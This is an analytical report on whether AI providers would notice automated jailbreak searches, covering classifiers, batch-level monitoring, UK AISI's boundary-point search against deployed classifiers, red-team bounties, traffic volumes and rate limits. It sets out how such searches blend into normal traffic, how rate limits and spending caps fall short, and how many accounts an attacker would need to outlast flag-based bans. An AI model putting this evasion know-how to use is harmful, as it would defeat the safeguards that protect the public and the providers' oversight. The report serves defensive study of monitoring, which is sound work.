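# Whether an attacker can run extended search against a deployed AI model without the provider noticing

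## What the provider sees and what counts as noticing

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them over the internet. People can type to a model in a chat window, and customers' software can send it requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface). A query is one request and its answer. Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and providers generally bill API customers by the token.

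Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Some also run safeguard classifiers, which check whether an exchange is harmful and can block it. A classifier can be a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests.

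Attackers can search for jailbreaks with a program as well as by hand. With ordinary paid access, the program can send thousands or millions of attempts and use the results of each to improve the next. These attempts reach the provider mixed in with other customers' traffic. Whether the provider would notice depends partly on what it records and partly on what counts as noticing, since the word covers several different events.

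### The path of one query

Customers need an account before they can send a query. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, which covers consumers, the company collects a name, email address and phone number at sign-up, and may collect payment details from people who buy access. For its API, OpenAI groups account information, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from what the customer writes. The account holder gets a secret key, which the customer's software attaches to each request, so every query is tied to an account.

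The request also has a network address and a time of arrival, and OpenAI's *Privacy policy* lists both among the data the company logs. The address is often weak evidence of who sent the request, because much business software runs on rented cloud machines, whose addresses identify a data centre.

The provider also sees the text. A request contains the customer's instructions and question, and in a conversation it commonly contains everything written so far by both sides. Classifiers may check the request before the model processes it and the answer as the model produces it. If a classifier labels a query as potentially harmful, the record of that label is a flag. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back while it runs further checks, and if a check fails the customer receives no text. Otherwise the answer goes back to the customer's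 software and the provider adds the tokens to the bill.

A provider can flag a request without concluding that the user broke its rules. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

After a query, the provider can still hold the account and payment details, the network address, the time, the number of tokens, the prompt, the response and any flags. How long it keeps the text varies. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and classifier outputs in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their text after processing the request.

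None of these records shows who is using the model. An account may belong to a company whose product serves thousands of people, all of whose questions reach the provider under the same key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and says its tool for spotting abusive end users also relies on the user information that customers send with their requests. The records also do not show the purpose of a query, so the provider has to infer it.

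### Extended search and what resembles it

Extended search is a loop in which a program proposes an input, sends it to the model, scores the answer, and keeps the input if its score beats the best so far. The next proposal starts from the input the program kept. The score can be as simple as whether the attempt was blocked. In tree search, the program keeps several promising attempts instead of one, drops the rest, and generates new variants of each attempt it kept.

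A loop of this kind tends to leave a recognisable trace of many similar queries, most of them failures, in an order that makes sense only in light of the answers. Defenders of image-recognition systems had mostly failed to tell malicious images from harmless ones by looking at each image alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on the hypothesis that the sequence of queries an attacker needs to construct a malicious image would look different from a sequence of ordinary queries.

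Repeated sampling doesn't use feedback from earlier attempts to choose later ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A provider looking back over such traffic would find similar queries, but no progression from one to the next.

A long ordinary conversation also involves feedback, because people respond to what they have just read. If the software resends the whole exchange with every new message, two successive queries may share nearly all their text. A detector that measured only text overlap would confuse such a conversation with a search, even though a conversation moves on to new topics while a search keeps returning to the same request.

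A distillation campaign collects a model's answers in bulk, without permission, to train another model. It resembles an extended search in volume but in little else. The collector asks many different questions and wants the answers as training data, whereas someone running a search uses nearly all the answers only to decide what to try next. A distillation campaign also has no particular need to ask for anything a classifier would block, so it can be very large and draw few flags.

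### Four meanings of noticing

"The provider noticed" can refer to any of these events:

- A classifier flags a query.
- The provider sees that one account's queries form a pattern.
- The provider works out that a single party runs several accounts, which is account linkage.
- One of the above happens before the search succeeds.

The provider can flag a single exchange from its text alone. Detecting a pattern requires some memory of what the account sent earlier, and linking accounts requires comparing their payment details, addresses, timing or text. To act in time, the provider has to work faster than the search.

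A provider can correctly flag many of an attacker's queries without seeing a pattern, linking the attacker's accounts or acting in time. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with two accounts under different names starts a search on Tuesday morning and sends 3,000 queries from each. At four that afternoon the search finds a jailbreak and stops. The provider's classifier runs overnight on stored logs, and by Wednesday morning it has flagged 400 of the 6,000 queries, all correctly. The flags are saved in chronological order, but no software totals them by account and nobody compares the two accounts.

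Suppose instead that the classifier had run live and blocked every query it flagged. Someone could then have acted on the flags before the search succeeded. But the successful query would not have been flagged, because a blocked query cannot succeed. A provider that read only its flags would have seen the 400 blocked queries. The successful query would have been among the 5,600 that the classifier let through, with nothing to distinguish it from the others, which got no forbidden help from the model.

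Providers do describe ways to detect patterns across flagged requests. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI sorts requests by risk and sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. A week gives a careless customer time to fix a product, but it may also give an attacker time to finish a fast automated search, depending on how many requests fail in the meantime. OpenAI can act faster on cybersecurity. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may suspend a customer's access immediately while it reviews suspicious activity that exceeds certain thresholds, which the document does not quantify.

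Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* separates the steps between flagging text and notifying a customer more clearly than most such documents. "Content classification" flags harmful text in individual prompts and answers. "Abuse pattern capture" then uses those flags to score a customer's usage by how often harmful text appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Recurring jailbreak attempts are given as one example of a sign of intent. A further review, automated or human, comes before Microsoft notifies the customer.

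None of these procedures solves the problem of an attacker who uses several accounts. Chen and colleagues addressed it by counting how many times the provider would detect the attacker before the attack succeeded. They assumed that an attacker could open any number of accounts, at some cost for each, and that the provider would cancel an account as soon as it detected an attack in progress. The count is therefore the number of replacement accounts the attacker has to pay for. By this measure, a defence can be worth having because it makes attacks more expensive, even if every determined attacker eventually succeeds.

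A provider that notices only after the search has succeeded can still limit the harm if it holds the text. It can look for the input that worked, retrain the classifier on it and close the accounts, perhaps before the attacker has made much use of that input. Claims that a provider "would detect" an attack often leave unclear whether it would notice the search itself or only discover the attack afterward.

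### Two levels of monitoring

Single-interaction monitoring judges each exchange on its own and can only produce flags. Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns over many interactions, within one account or across accounts. The other kinds of noticing all depend on batch-level monitoring, except where a flag alone arrives in time. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, reports an automated search that beat two deployed classifiers on accounts exempt from bans. The paper uses the same two terms and recommends batch-level monitoring.

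OpenAI and Anthropic agree that judging one exchange at a time is insufficient. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually. It lists repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts among the risks that may show only when interactions are viewed together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* goes further and argues that detection requires storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Both companies had a reason to stress the point, since they were explaining new monitoring arrangements to customers who dislike having their data kept. It still seems correct, because a system that discards each exchange before the next one arrives has nothing to compare it with.

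As an intermediate option, a provider can discard the text and keep a count of flags. OpenAI appears to do something like this in cybersecurity, since it applies thresholds of suspicious activity to zero-retention organisations as well as to others. Counting flags is a limited form of batch-level monitoring. It would catch an account that triggers the classifier 3,000 times in a day, but it would miss a search whose queries rarely trigger it, and the provider could not tell from the count that 3,000 flags came from variations on one request.

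### How often a detector is wrong

Three numbers determine how useful a detector is. The detection rate is the share of real searches that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent queries or accounts that it flags. The base rate is how common real searches are among all queries or accounts.

Suppose a provider has a million active accounts, ten of which are running an extended search. Its detector marks nine of the ten, but it also wrongly marks 0.1% of the innocent accounts, which is about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,009 marked accounts, fewer than one in a hundred is running a search. If the provider closed them all, it would expel about a thousand paying customers to stop nine attackers. For a marked account to be roughly as likely to be guilty as innocent, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about ten innocent accounts in the million.

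It also matters whether the false-positive rate is measured per query or per account. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent as queries, fifty times stricter than some earlier work, and still warned that practice might require a lower rate. At 0.1%, an innocent customer who sends 10,000 queries a day gets ten false flags a day on average. A provider therefore cannot treat one flag as proof that such a customer is attacking, and would do better to pool many flags before judging an account.

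Providers usually use human review to correct false positives. Anthropic says that people who review flags confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers whose traffic its staff do not review. People work more slowly than software, however, so this added accuracy may take more time.

### Innocent customers who look like attackers

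In practice, false positives would be concentrated among customers whose work resembles an attacker's search, although the illustration above treats all innocent accounts alike.

Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it will refuse. A safety evaluation may send thousands of harmful requests, often the same request in several wordings, to count how many the model declines. These requests can trigger many flags, as an attack would. But they are usually written before the evaluation starts, so the traffic looks more like repeated sampling than like a loop that adapts to the model's responses.

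Automatic prompt tuning uses the same loop as an attacker's search but doesn't raise flags. A company that wants the best wording for an instruction, such as one for sorting customer complaints, can have software repeatedly propose a wording, try it on test cases, score the results and keep the best one. This is extended search with a harmless goal, and a detector that relied only on traffic patterns couldn't distinguish it from an attack.

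Coding agents are programs in which a model writes software, runs it and tries again when a test fails. They can send dozens of slightly different versions of the same long text at machine speed and keep whatever works. If the software involves computer security, the provider's safeguards may also flag the attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards, which it is still calibrating, may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

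Authorised testers are the hardest case, because a provider or a government may ask them to run exactly the search that an attacker would run. Their traffic can be identical to an attacker's, so the provider needs another source of information to know that they have permission. OpenAI has a reviewed programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which each approval covers a particular person or organisation, project and model. This removes some false positives, but the provider still has to trust that the person using an approved key is the approved tester. Some of the misuse that Anthropic has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers, and a thief with an approved tester's key could run a search that the provider would mistake for authorised testing.

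## Tests of deployed systems by outside researchers

In November 2025, UK AISI ran an automated search that beat the classifiers deployed on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a provider would notice such a search. Because the accounts were exempt from bans, the test is good evidence of how large the search is and what it costs, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone would have stopped it.

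### The search of November 2025

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searched for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. Its only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each query, and it found a universal jailbreak for each model tested.

The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against GPT-5's input classifier, which checks what the user sends. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent at Anthropic and roughly half that at OpenAI.

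These prices cover the queries alone. The method took months of research to develop, and according to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The search dealt only with the classifiers. The team used simple, manually discovered jailbreaks to get past the refusals that the companies had trained into the models themselves. Few attackers could do all this today, and Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to resist less skilled ones, but Davies and colleagues think sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring similar ideas.

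For comparison, the team ran the same search against a weak classifier, made by instructing GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to answer "block" or "allow". Three runs finished after roughly 25,000 to 30,000 queries each. Runs against the commercial classifiers took 22 to 32 times as many. The better classifiers did not stop the search, but they made it much longer, which gives a batch-level monitor more to find.

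The finished jailbreaks worked on questions that the search had not used. The team graded each answer against a list of technical details that a harmful answer would contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers scored 25.5% on average with the jailbreak alone and 68% with some basic extra prompting, and GPT-5's scored 75.6%. These averages exclude attempts that the classifier blocked or the model refused. An attacker using the finished jailbreak would therefore probably have kept triggering some flags, giving a provider that missed the search another chance to notice.

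Davies and colleagues write that the search itself set off many flags, but they give no count in their results or in the appendix on defences. The abstract of the conference version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* refers only to "a relatively large number of flags". The team chose not to publish detailed findings about safeguards still in use, which may explain why they left out the number.

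The search must have triggered a nontrivial number of flags, since the program has no basis for choosing among queries if they all pass. But that number could be 1% of the queries or 60%. If a provider bans an account after a fixed number of flags, the total determines how many accounts the search uses up. Outsiders cannot calculate this for OpenAI because they don't know the total, and OpenAI does not publish its thresholds.

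### The exemption from bans

The exemption covered both the development of the search and the final runs. Davies and colleagues write that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. In discussing the limits of their work, they say a little more firmly that so many flags would lead to bans across a range of systems under realistic conditions.

Both statements are plausible predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed to the team that the attack was new to them, and they know how their own enforcement works. But the team did not measure how many queries an ordinary account could send before the provider closed it. The companies presumably also knew whose accounts these were, so the test could not show whether their staff or software would have distinguished the traffic from other users' traffic.

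A ban would not necessarily have ended the search, either. The team's record of which changes had worked was on its own computers, so an attacker could continue from a new account. Quick bans might still make the search impractical. If each account lasted 1,000 queries, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would have needed 660 accounts. Slower bans might make little difference, and the test provides no evidence about which case is more likely.

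It is strong evidence that judging each exchange on its own was not enough. Both companies had already paid outsiders to attack these safeguards and put considerable effort into strengthening them. The program still got past them, even though it received only the least informative feedback a classifier can give.

UK AISI inferred its recommendation of batch-level monitoring from this failure, and did not build such a monitor or test one against the search. Davies and colleagues count even banning an account for repeated flags as an example of batch-level monitoring. They also suggest borrowing from ordinary computer security, where defenders combine live checks with later analysis, draw on several sources of data, and design the system to keep working when some checks fail.

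According to the appendix on defences, Anthropic reproduced the attack and did a preliminary analysis of changes to the classifiers, without published figures. It found that classifiers based on probes may be more resistant to the attack than classifiers that read text. Training a classifier on successful attack strings may also help it catch new ones. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query may help too, even when the search can beat either of them alone. Davies and colleagues expect such measures to slow and complicate an attack, but doubt that they could prevent it entirely.

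### Human testing of the same kind of safeguard

Before the automated search, the main evidence about these safeguards came from red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as it appeared. Anthropic reports that this design reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing and led to a 0.38% increase in refusals of harmless queries.

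Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one of them used a fully universal jailbreak.

Anthropic has since replaced the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also ran it in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

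Cunningham and colleagues tested three other designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on customer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (last generation) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
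| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design had the lowest rate of discovery, which is encouraging, but it also had the smallest test, so the evidence is weaker than "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" suggests. If the design had been no better than the previous generation, testers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by luck. Four of the previous generation's 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions. At that rate, testers would find no such attack in a test of this size about a third of the time. These estimates treat the queries as independent, which they are not, and Anthropic changed four of the questions and the rewards between tests.

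The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% of queries. The drop is about a third when measured from the last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%.

Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks that other testers find. In the bounty on the two-stage design, no participant found a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

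The same doubt applies to the final design, because UK AISI's search against Anthropic used more than three times as many queries as the whole human test, and each query could build on the results of earlier ones. The team probably attacked an earlier design, since it dates those classifiers to 27 November, a few days before Anthropic began its background trial. Davies and colleagues report no search of similar length against the successor.

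The human tests do not settle whether a provider would act against an attacker, because participants had permission to attack and banning them for triggering the classifier would have defeated the bounty's purpose. But one of the rules used is directly relevant to whether a provider would notice an attacker. To distinguish red-teamers from people who might have been using the programme's access for something else, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%.

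If the classifier had refused 5% of UK AISI's 660,000 queries, a hundred times the refusal rate on customer traffic, the provider would have had 33,000 refusals to look at. The same volume of ordinary traffic would produce about 330. Even a provider that kept only totals for each account could see the difference.

The probe's decisions to send an exchange for closer inspection would be much less informative, because it sent about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, or some 36,000 of 660,000 exchanges.

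The team used the 5% rule for bookkeeping and did not test it as a detector. They did not report how many real red-teamers fell below 5%, or how many innocent customers would be above it, as a company running safety evaluations easily could be. Harmless queries on the same account also lower the percentage, so a provider would want to look at the number of refusals as well.

### Tests in 2026 and the companies' changes

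In its system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, OpenAI says that government testers at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious query that OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented UK AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers.

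Six hours of expert work may involve far fewer queries than an automated search. Participants in Anthropic's two human tests averaged roughly 80 to 115 attempts an hour, which would come to between 500 and 700 queries in six hours, about a thousandth of the number in the automated search. OpenAI does not report how many queries the experts made, and the number could be much higher if they used automated tools. If it was close to this estimate, a monitor that looked for unusual volume would have had little chance of detecting the work, and one that counted flags would have had to act on a few hundred at most.

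CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, presents the GPT-5.5 result as part of a new era that began with the automated search. OpenAI's card mentions only expert red-teaming, so it does not support that connection. Experts had also achieved similar times before. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed over seven hours for the newer one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the expert effort required rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, and adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

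The increase was also uneven. Davies says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Stronger safeguards make an attacker work longer, which gives the provider more to notice, but only on subjects where the provider has invested in them. A ten-minute manual attack may end before there is any pattern to detect.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to CNAS, Anthropic's system card reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke the model too. Anthropic described that finding as potentially narrow and not universal, while the US government considered it serious enough to restrict access to the model. Jailbreaking a released model could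 show whether the provider notices, but CNAS does not say how many queries were used or whether Anthropic had seen anything before the reports reached officials.

None of these reports says whether bans were in force during the tests. The GPT-5.5 card describes OpenAI's account-level enforcement in cybersecurity. Short of suspending or banning an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests or restrict its access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The card doesn't state whether UK AISI's accounts were subject to these measures, so the six-hour jailbreak isn't evidence that an attacker could stay below the thresholds that trigger them.

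It is also hard to tell how far the companies changed their monitoring in response to the November search. UK AISI told both companies about its findings at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced the attack. According to UK AISI, both have since developed countermeasures specific to the attack and are still testing them with the institute. Neither the institute nor its paper describes these countermeasures, apart from Anthropic's preliminary work on classifiers. They could include a detector for the search's pattern of queries or consist only of better classifiers.

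Other researchers would have difficulty filling the gap. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave, who co-wrote the article, leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release. Both companies run bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply for a place, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get express consent before they publish anything. A participant who learned how long an ordinary account can run a search before being blocked might therefore not be free to publish the finding.

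## How large a search is beside normal traffic, and what rate limits do

Without a test on ordinary accounts, the next best guide to whether a provider would notice a search is the search's size relative to normal traffic and rate limits. Researchers have reported how many queries their searches took, and Google and OpenAI have stated how many tokens their APIs handle. Providers also publish many of their rate limits, the caps on how many requests or tokens an account may send in a given time.

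### How many queries a search takes

Published searches range from a few dozen queries to more than half a million. PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, two automated searches from 2023, took tens of queries for each harmful request. Best-of-N, a form of repeated sampling from 2024, took thousands. All three results are now dated because their targets relied mostly on trained refusals and lacked the dedicated classifiers that Davies and colleagues faced in UK AISI's test.

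| Method and target | Published | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 2023 | Tens |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 2023 | Tens |
| Best-of-N | 2024 | Thousands |
| UK AISI's search, weak test classifier | 2026 | 25,000–30,000 |
| UK AISI's search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 660,000 |
| UK AISI's search, GPT-5 | 2026 | 800,000 |

The counts measure slightly different things, because the early searches had to start again for each new harmful request, whereas UK AISI's 660,000 queries produced a universal jailbreak. The counts have grown mainly because the targets have become harder to jailbreak.

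No volume alarm could catch a search of twenty queries, because a coding agent can send more than that while fixing one bug. On a weakly guarded model, the provider would have to notice such a search from its content. A volume alarm is much more likely to catch the 660,000-query search, and one that missed it would also miss nearly everything else in the table.

### What providers have said about their traffic

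The most recent figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said on 28 October 2026 that the company's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was a 40% rise in three months. The figure was about 22 billion in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026).

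OpenAI's figure is older, from its DevDay conference in October 2025, where it said its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute (OpenAI, 2025). Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that the company compared this with 200 million in 2023, a thirtyfold increase. A company called Panto gives a 2026 figure of 15 billion on its blog, which is plausible given that growth but second-hand. The calculations below use 6 billion, so they overstate a search's share of today's traffic.

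Anthropic's *Rate limits* specifies how much each customer may send but does not give the company's total traffic. This section therefore has to compare the size of a search against Anthropic's classifiers with the traffic of other companies.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor guide to real usage. A single request with a long document can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. Google's total also covers all of its AI products, so it isn't directly comparable with the API figures.

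### One search as a share of the total

Assuming each query uses 1,000 tokens, including the answer, the whole search uses 660 million tokens. The 1,000-token figure is probably high, since each query costs only a twentieth of a cent.

At its 2025 rate of 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, OpenAI's API would process that many tokens in 6.6 seconds. Google's, at 46 trillion a day, would take a little over one second. A search completed within a day would account for about one in 13,000 of the tokens OpenAI's API processed that day, or about one in 70,000 of Google's.

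For GPT-5, the search can be compared almost directly with normal traffic, because Davies and colleagues date the OpenAI classifier they attacked to 6–7 November 2025, a month after OpenAI announced the 6 billion figure. At the same assumed 1,000 tokens a query, their 800,000 queries would equal eight seconds of the API's traffic.

The search is even harder to notice if the attacker spreads it over a longer time. At 1,000 queries a minute, 660,000 queries take 11 hours, and the search adds one token to every 6,000 in OpenAI's traffic while it runs. At 50 queries a minute, it takes about nine days and adds one token to every 120,000.

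Normal traffic growth alone would hide the search. Google's API traffic grew by roughly 10 billion tokens a minute between its July and October announcements, an average increase of about 100 million tokens a minute each day. The faster version of the search adds 1 million tokens a minute, about a hundredth of one day's growth.

The search is a larger share of traffic when measured in queries instead of tokens, because its queries are probably shorter than average. If the average API query uses 10,000 tokens (again an assumption), OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute correspond to 600,000 queries. A search running at 1,000 queries a minute would then be one query in 600, or 0.17% of traffic. Even so, a provider's traffic surely varies by much more than that between a Tuesday afternoon and a Sunday night.

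An alarm on total volume would therefore miss the search. Even if a provider with OpenAI's 2025 volume could predict its token traffic to within 1%, an attacker would have to send 60,000 queries a minute to exceed that margin.

Checking each account's volume separately is more promising, but some customers use far more tokens than any search would. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that this user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month. At that rate, the user consumes as many tokens as the entire search, 660 million, in less than five hours. According to Pichai, nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and more than 2,000 enterprises used over 100 billion. A customer using 100 billion tokens a year would use 660 million in two or three days.

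The same volume would be much more unusual on an account opened yesterday. A provider could compare each account with others of the same age and size, or with its own past. But a new business can also go from no queries to hundreds of thousands in a day when it launches a product, so this comparison would give the provider a reason to review an account but little basis for closing it.

### What the published limits allow

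When a request arrives, the provider's software checks the account's remaining allowance. If none is left, it returns an error and the customer has to wait. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second. OpenAI's *Rate limits* says that failed requests also count toward the limit, so customers can't get around it by resending them.

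OpenAI and Anthropic sort API customers into tiers. The table gives limits for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows how long one account using its full allowance would take to send 660,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each, if nearly all the tokens were input.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Time for the search |
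|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million | 11 hours |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million | 2 h 45 min |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million | 44 min |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million (input) | 5 h 30 min |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million (input) | 2 h 12 min |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million (input) | 66 min |

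A real search would be slower, because the program has to wait for some answers before choosing its next queries. But none of these limits would stop it, and the slowest would delay it only until the next morning.

OpenAI automatically moves customers to a higher tier once they have bought enough credit. Build requires $5, Launch $100 and Grow $500. If the search cost $330 at OpenAI, as it did at Anthropic, buying enough credit for it would put the attacker's account in Launch, which has a higher limit than Build.

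Anthropic used to work in a similar way. In October 2025, its *Rate limits* listed a deposit for each tier, starting at $5 for a monthly cap of $100. Now, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, the company assigns tiers automatically from usage history and account standing, and customers cannot move up by making a deposit or purchase. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier below Start, with lower, unpublished limits that Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. The five and a half hours in the table therefore apply to an account that already has some usage history.

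Slowing a search helps only if the provider is checking the account's flags in the meantime. An 11-hour search would finish well within the seven days that OpenAI usually allows an organisation after repeated high-risk requests. At 50 queries a minute, the search would still be running on the seventh day, and the provider could cut it off. But an attacker could undo the delay by running twenty accounts at once, because rate limits apply to each organisation separately.

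### Different limits fall on different customers

The three providers give similar reasons for their limits. OpenAI mentions abuse, but its example is an attacker who floods the API to overload it. OpenAI also wants to share capacity fairly and keep the service stable. Anthropic adds that limits reduce accidental overspending. Limits that serve these purposes can still allow many queries from a patient customer who pays for each one, and an extended search can look like that customer's traffic.

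A cap on requests slows any program that sends many short queries. It also lets the provider easily check for accounts that stay at the cap for hours. But safety evaluations and coding agents can also stay at the cap that long, and their users would be the first to complain if it were lowered.

Token limits restrict customers who send long documents more than attackers who send short queries. OpenAI's Build allowance of a million tokens a minute lets a customer send ten 100,000-token documents or a program send 5,000 200-token queries in that time. Tightening this limit would hurt a law firm reading contracts long before it hurt someone running a search with short queries. Anthropic's input limit is also looser than it appears for repetitive traffic, because text already stored from an earlier request doesn't count toward it.

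Spending caps have a similar weakness, because the search would cost only $330. That is below the $500 monthly cap on OpenAI's lowest paid tier and on Anthropic's Start tier. Google is stricter with new customers. Its first paid tier has a $250 cap and, depending on the account's history, may also have a limit of $10 in any ten minutes. If queries cost the same there as at Anthropic, the ten-minute limit would stretch the search to five and a half hours and the cap would interrupt it after 500,000 queries.

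The attacker could then move up a tier at Google after paying $100 and waiting three days from the first payment. The next tier requires $1,000 and 30 days. Waiting periods are harder to get around than deposits, because an attacker with a stolen credit card can pay a deposit at once but can't make an account older. Honest new customers have to wait too, which may not be possible for a company about to launch a product.

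Providers also limit how fast traffic can grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every fifteen minutes, and its system can reject requests when traffic grows too quickly, even if it is within the other limits. Anthropic has similar "acceleration limits". These would reveal a search that started at full speed, but they would also affect a shop whose traffic jumped on the first morning of a sale. A search that ran at a steady thousand queries a minute, or built up gradually, would be unlikely to trigger them.

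Anthropic lets a Start customer queue 200,000 requests for bulk processing when capacity is available. This suits repeated sampling better than extended search, which has to wait for answers before sending more requests. But all the requests in a bulk job arrive together, so the provider could compare them before the model answers any.

None of these limits directly restricts an attacker who uses the model through another company's product. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects, so the attacker's queries count against the product's allowance. OpenAI suggests that customers set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their own users, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. A search inside a large product may therefore meet no limit unless the company running the product sets one, and that company has never seen the provider's flags.

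### Counting flags instead of queries

A limit on flags restricts accounts based on what their queries contain. The real flag rate and ban threshold are not public, so suppose the safeguard classifier flags one query in three and the provider bans an account at its tenth flag. Each account would last about 30 queries. Over 660,000 queries, the search would collect 220,000 flags and use up about 22,000 accounts.

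The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of queries multiplied by the share flagged, divided by the number of flags allowed per account. This formula assumes that the provider acts immediately, never removes a flag and does not link the accounts. It also assumes that the attacker can continue the search on each new account from where the last one stopped.

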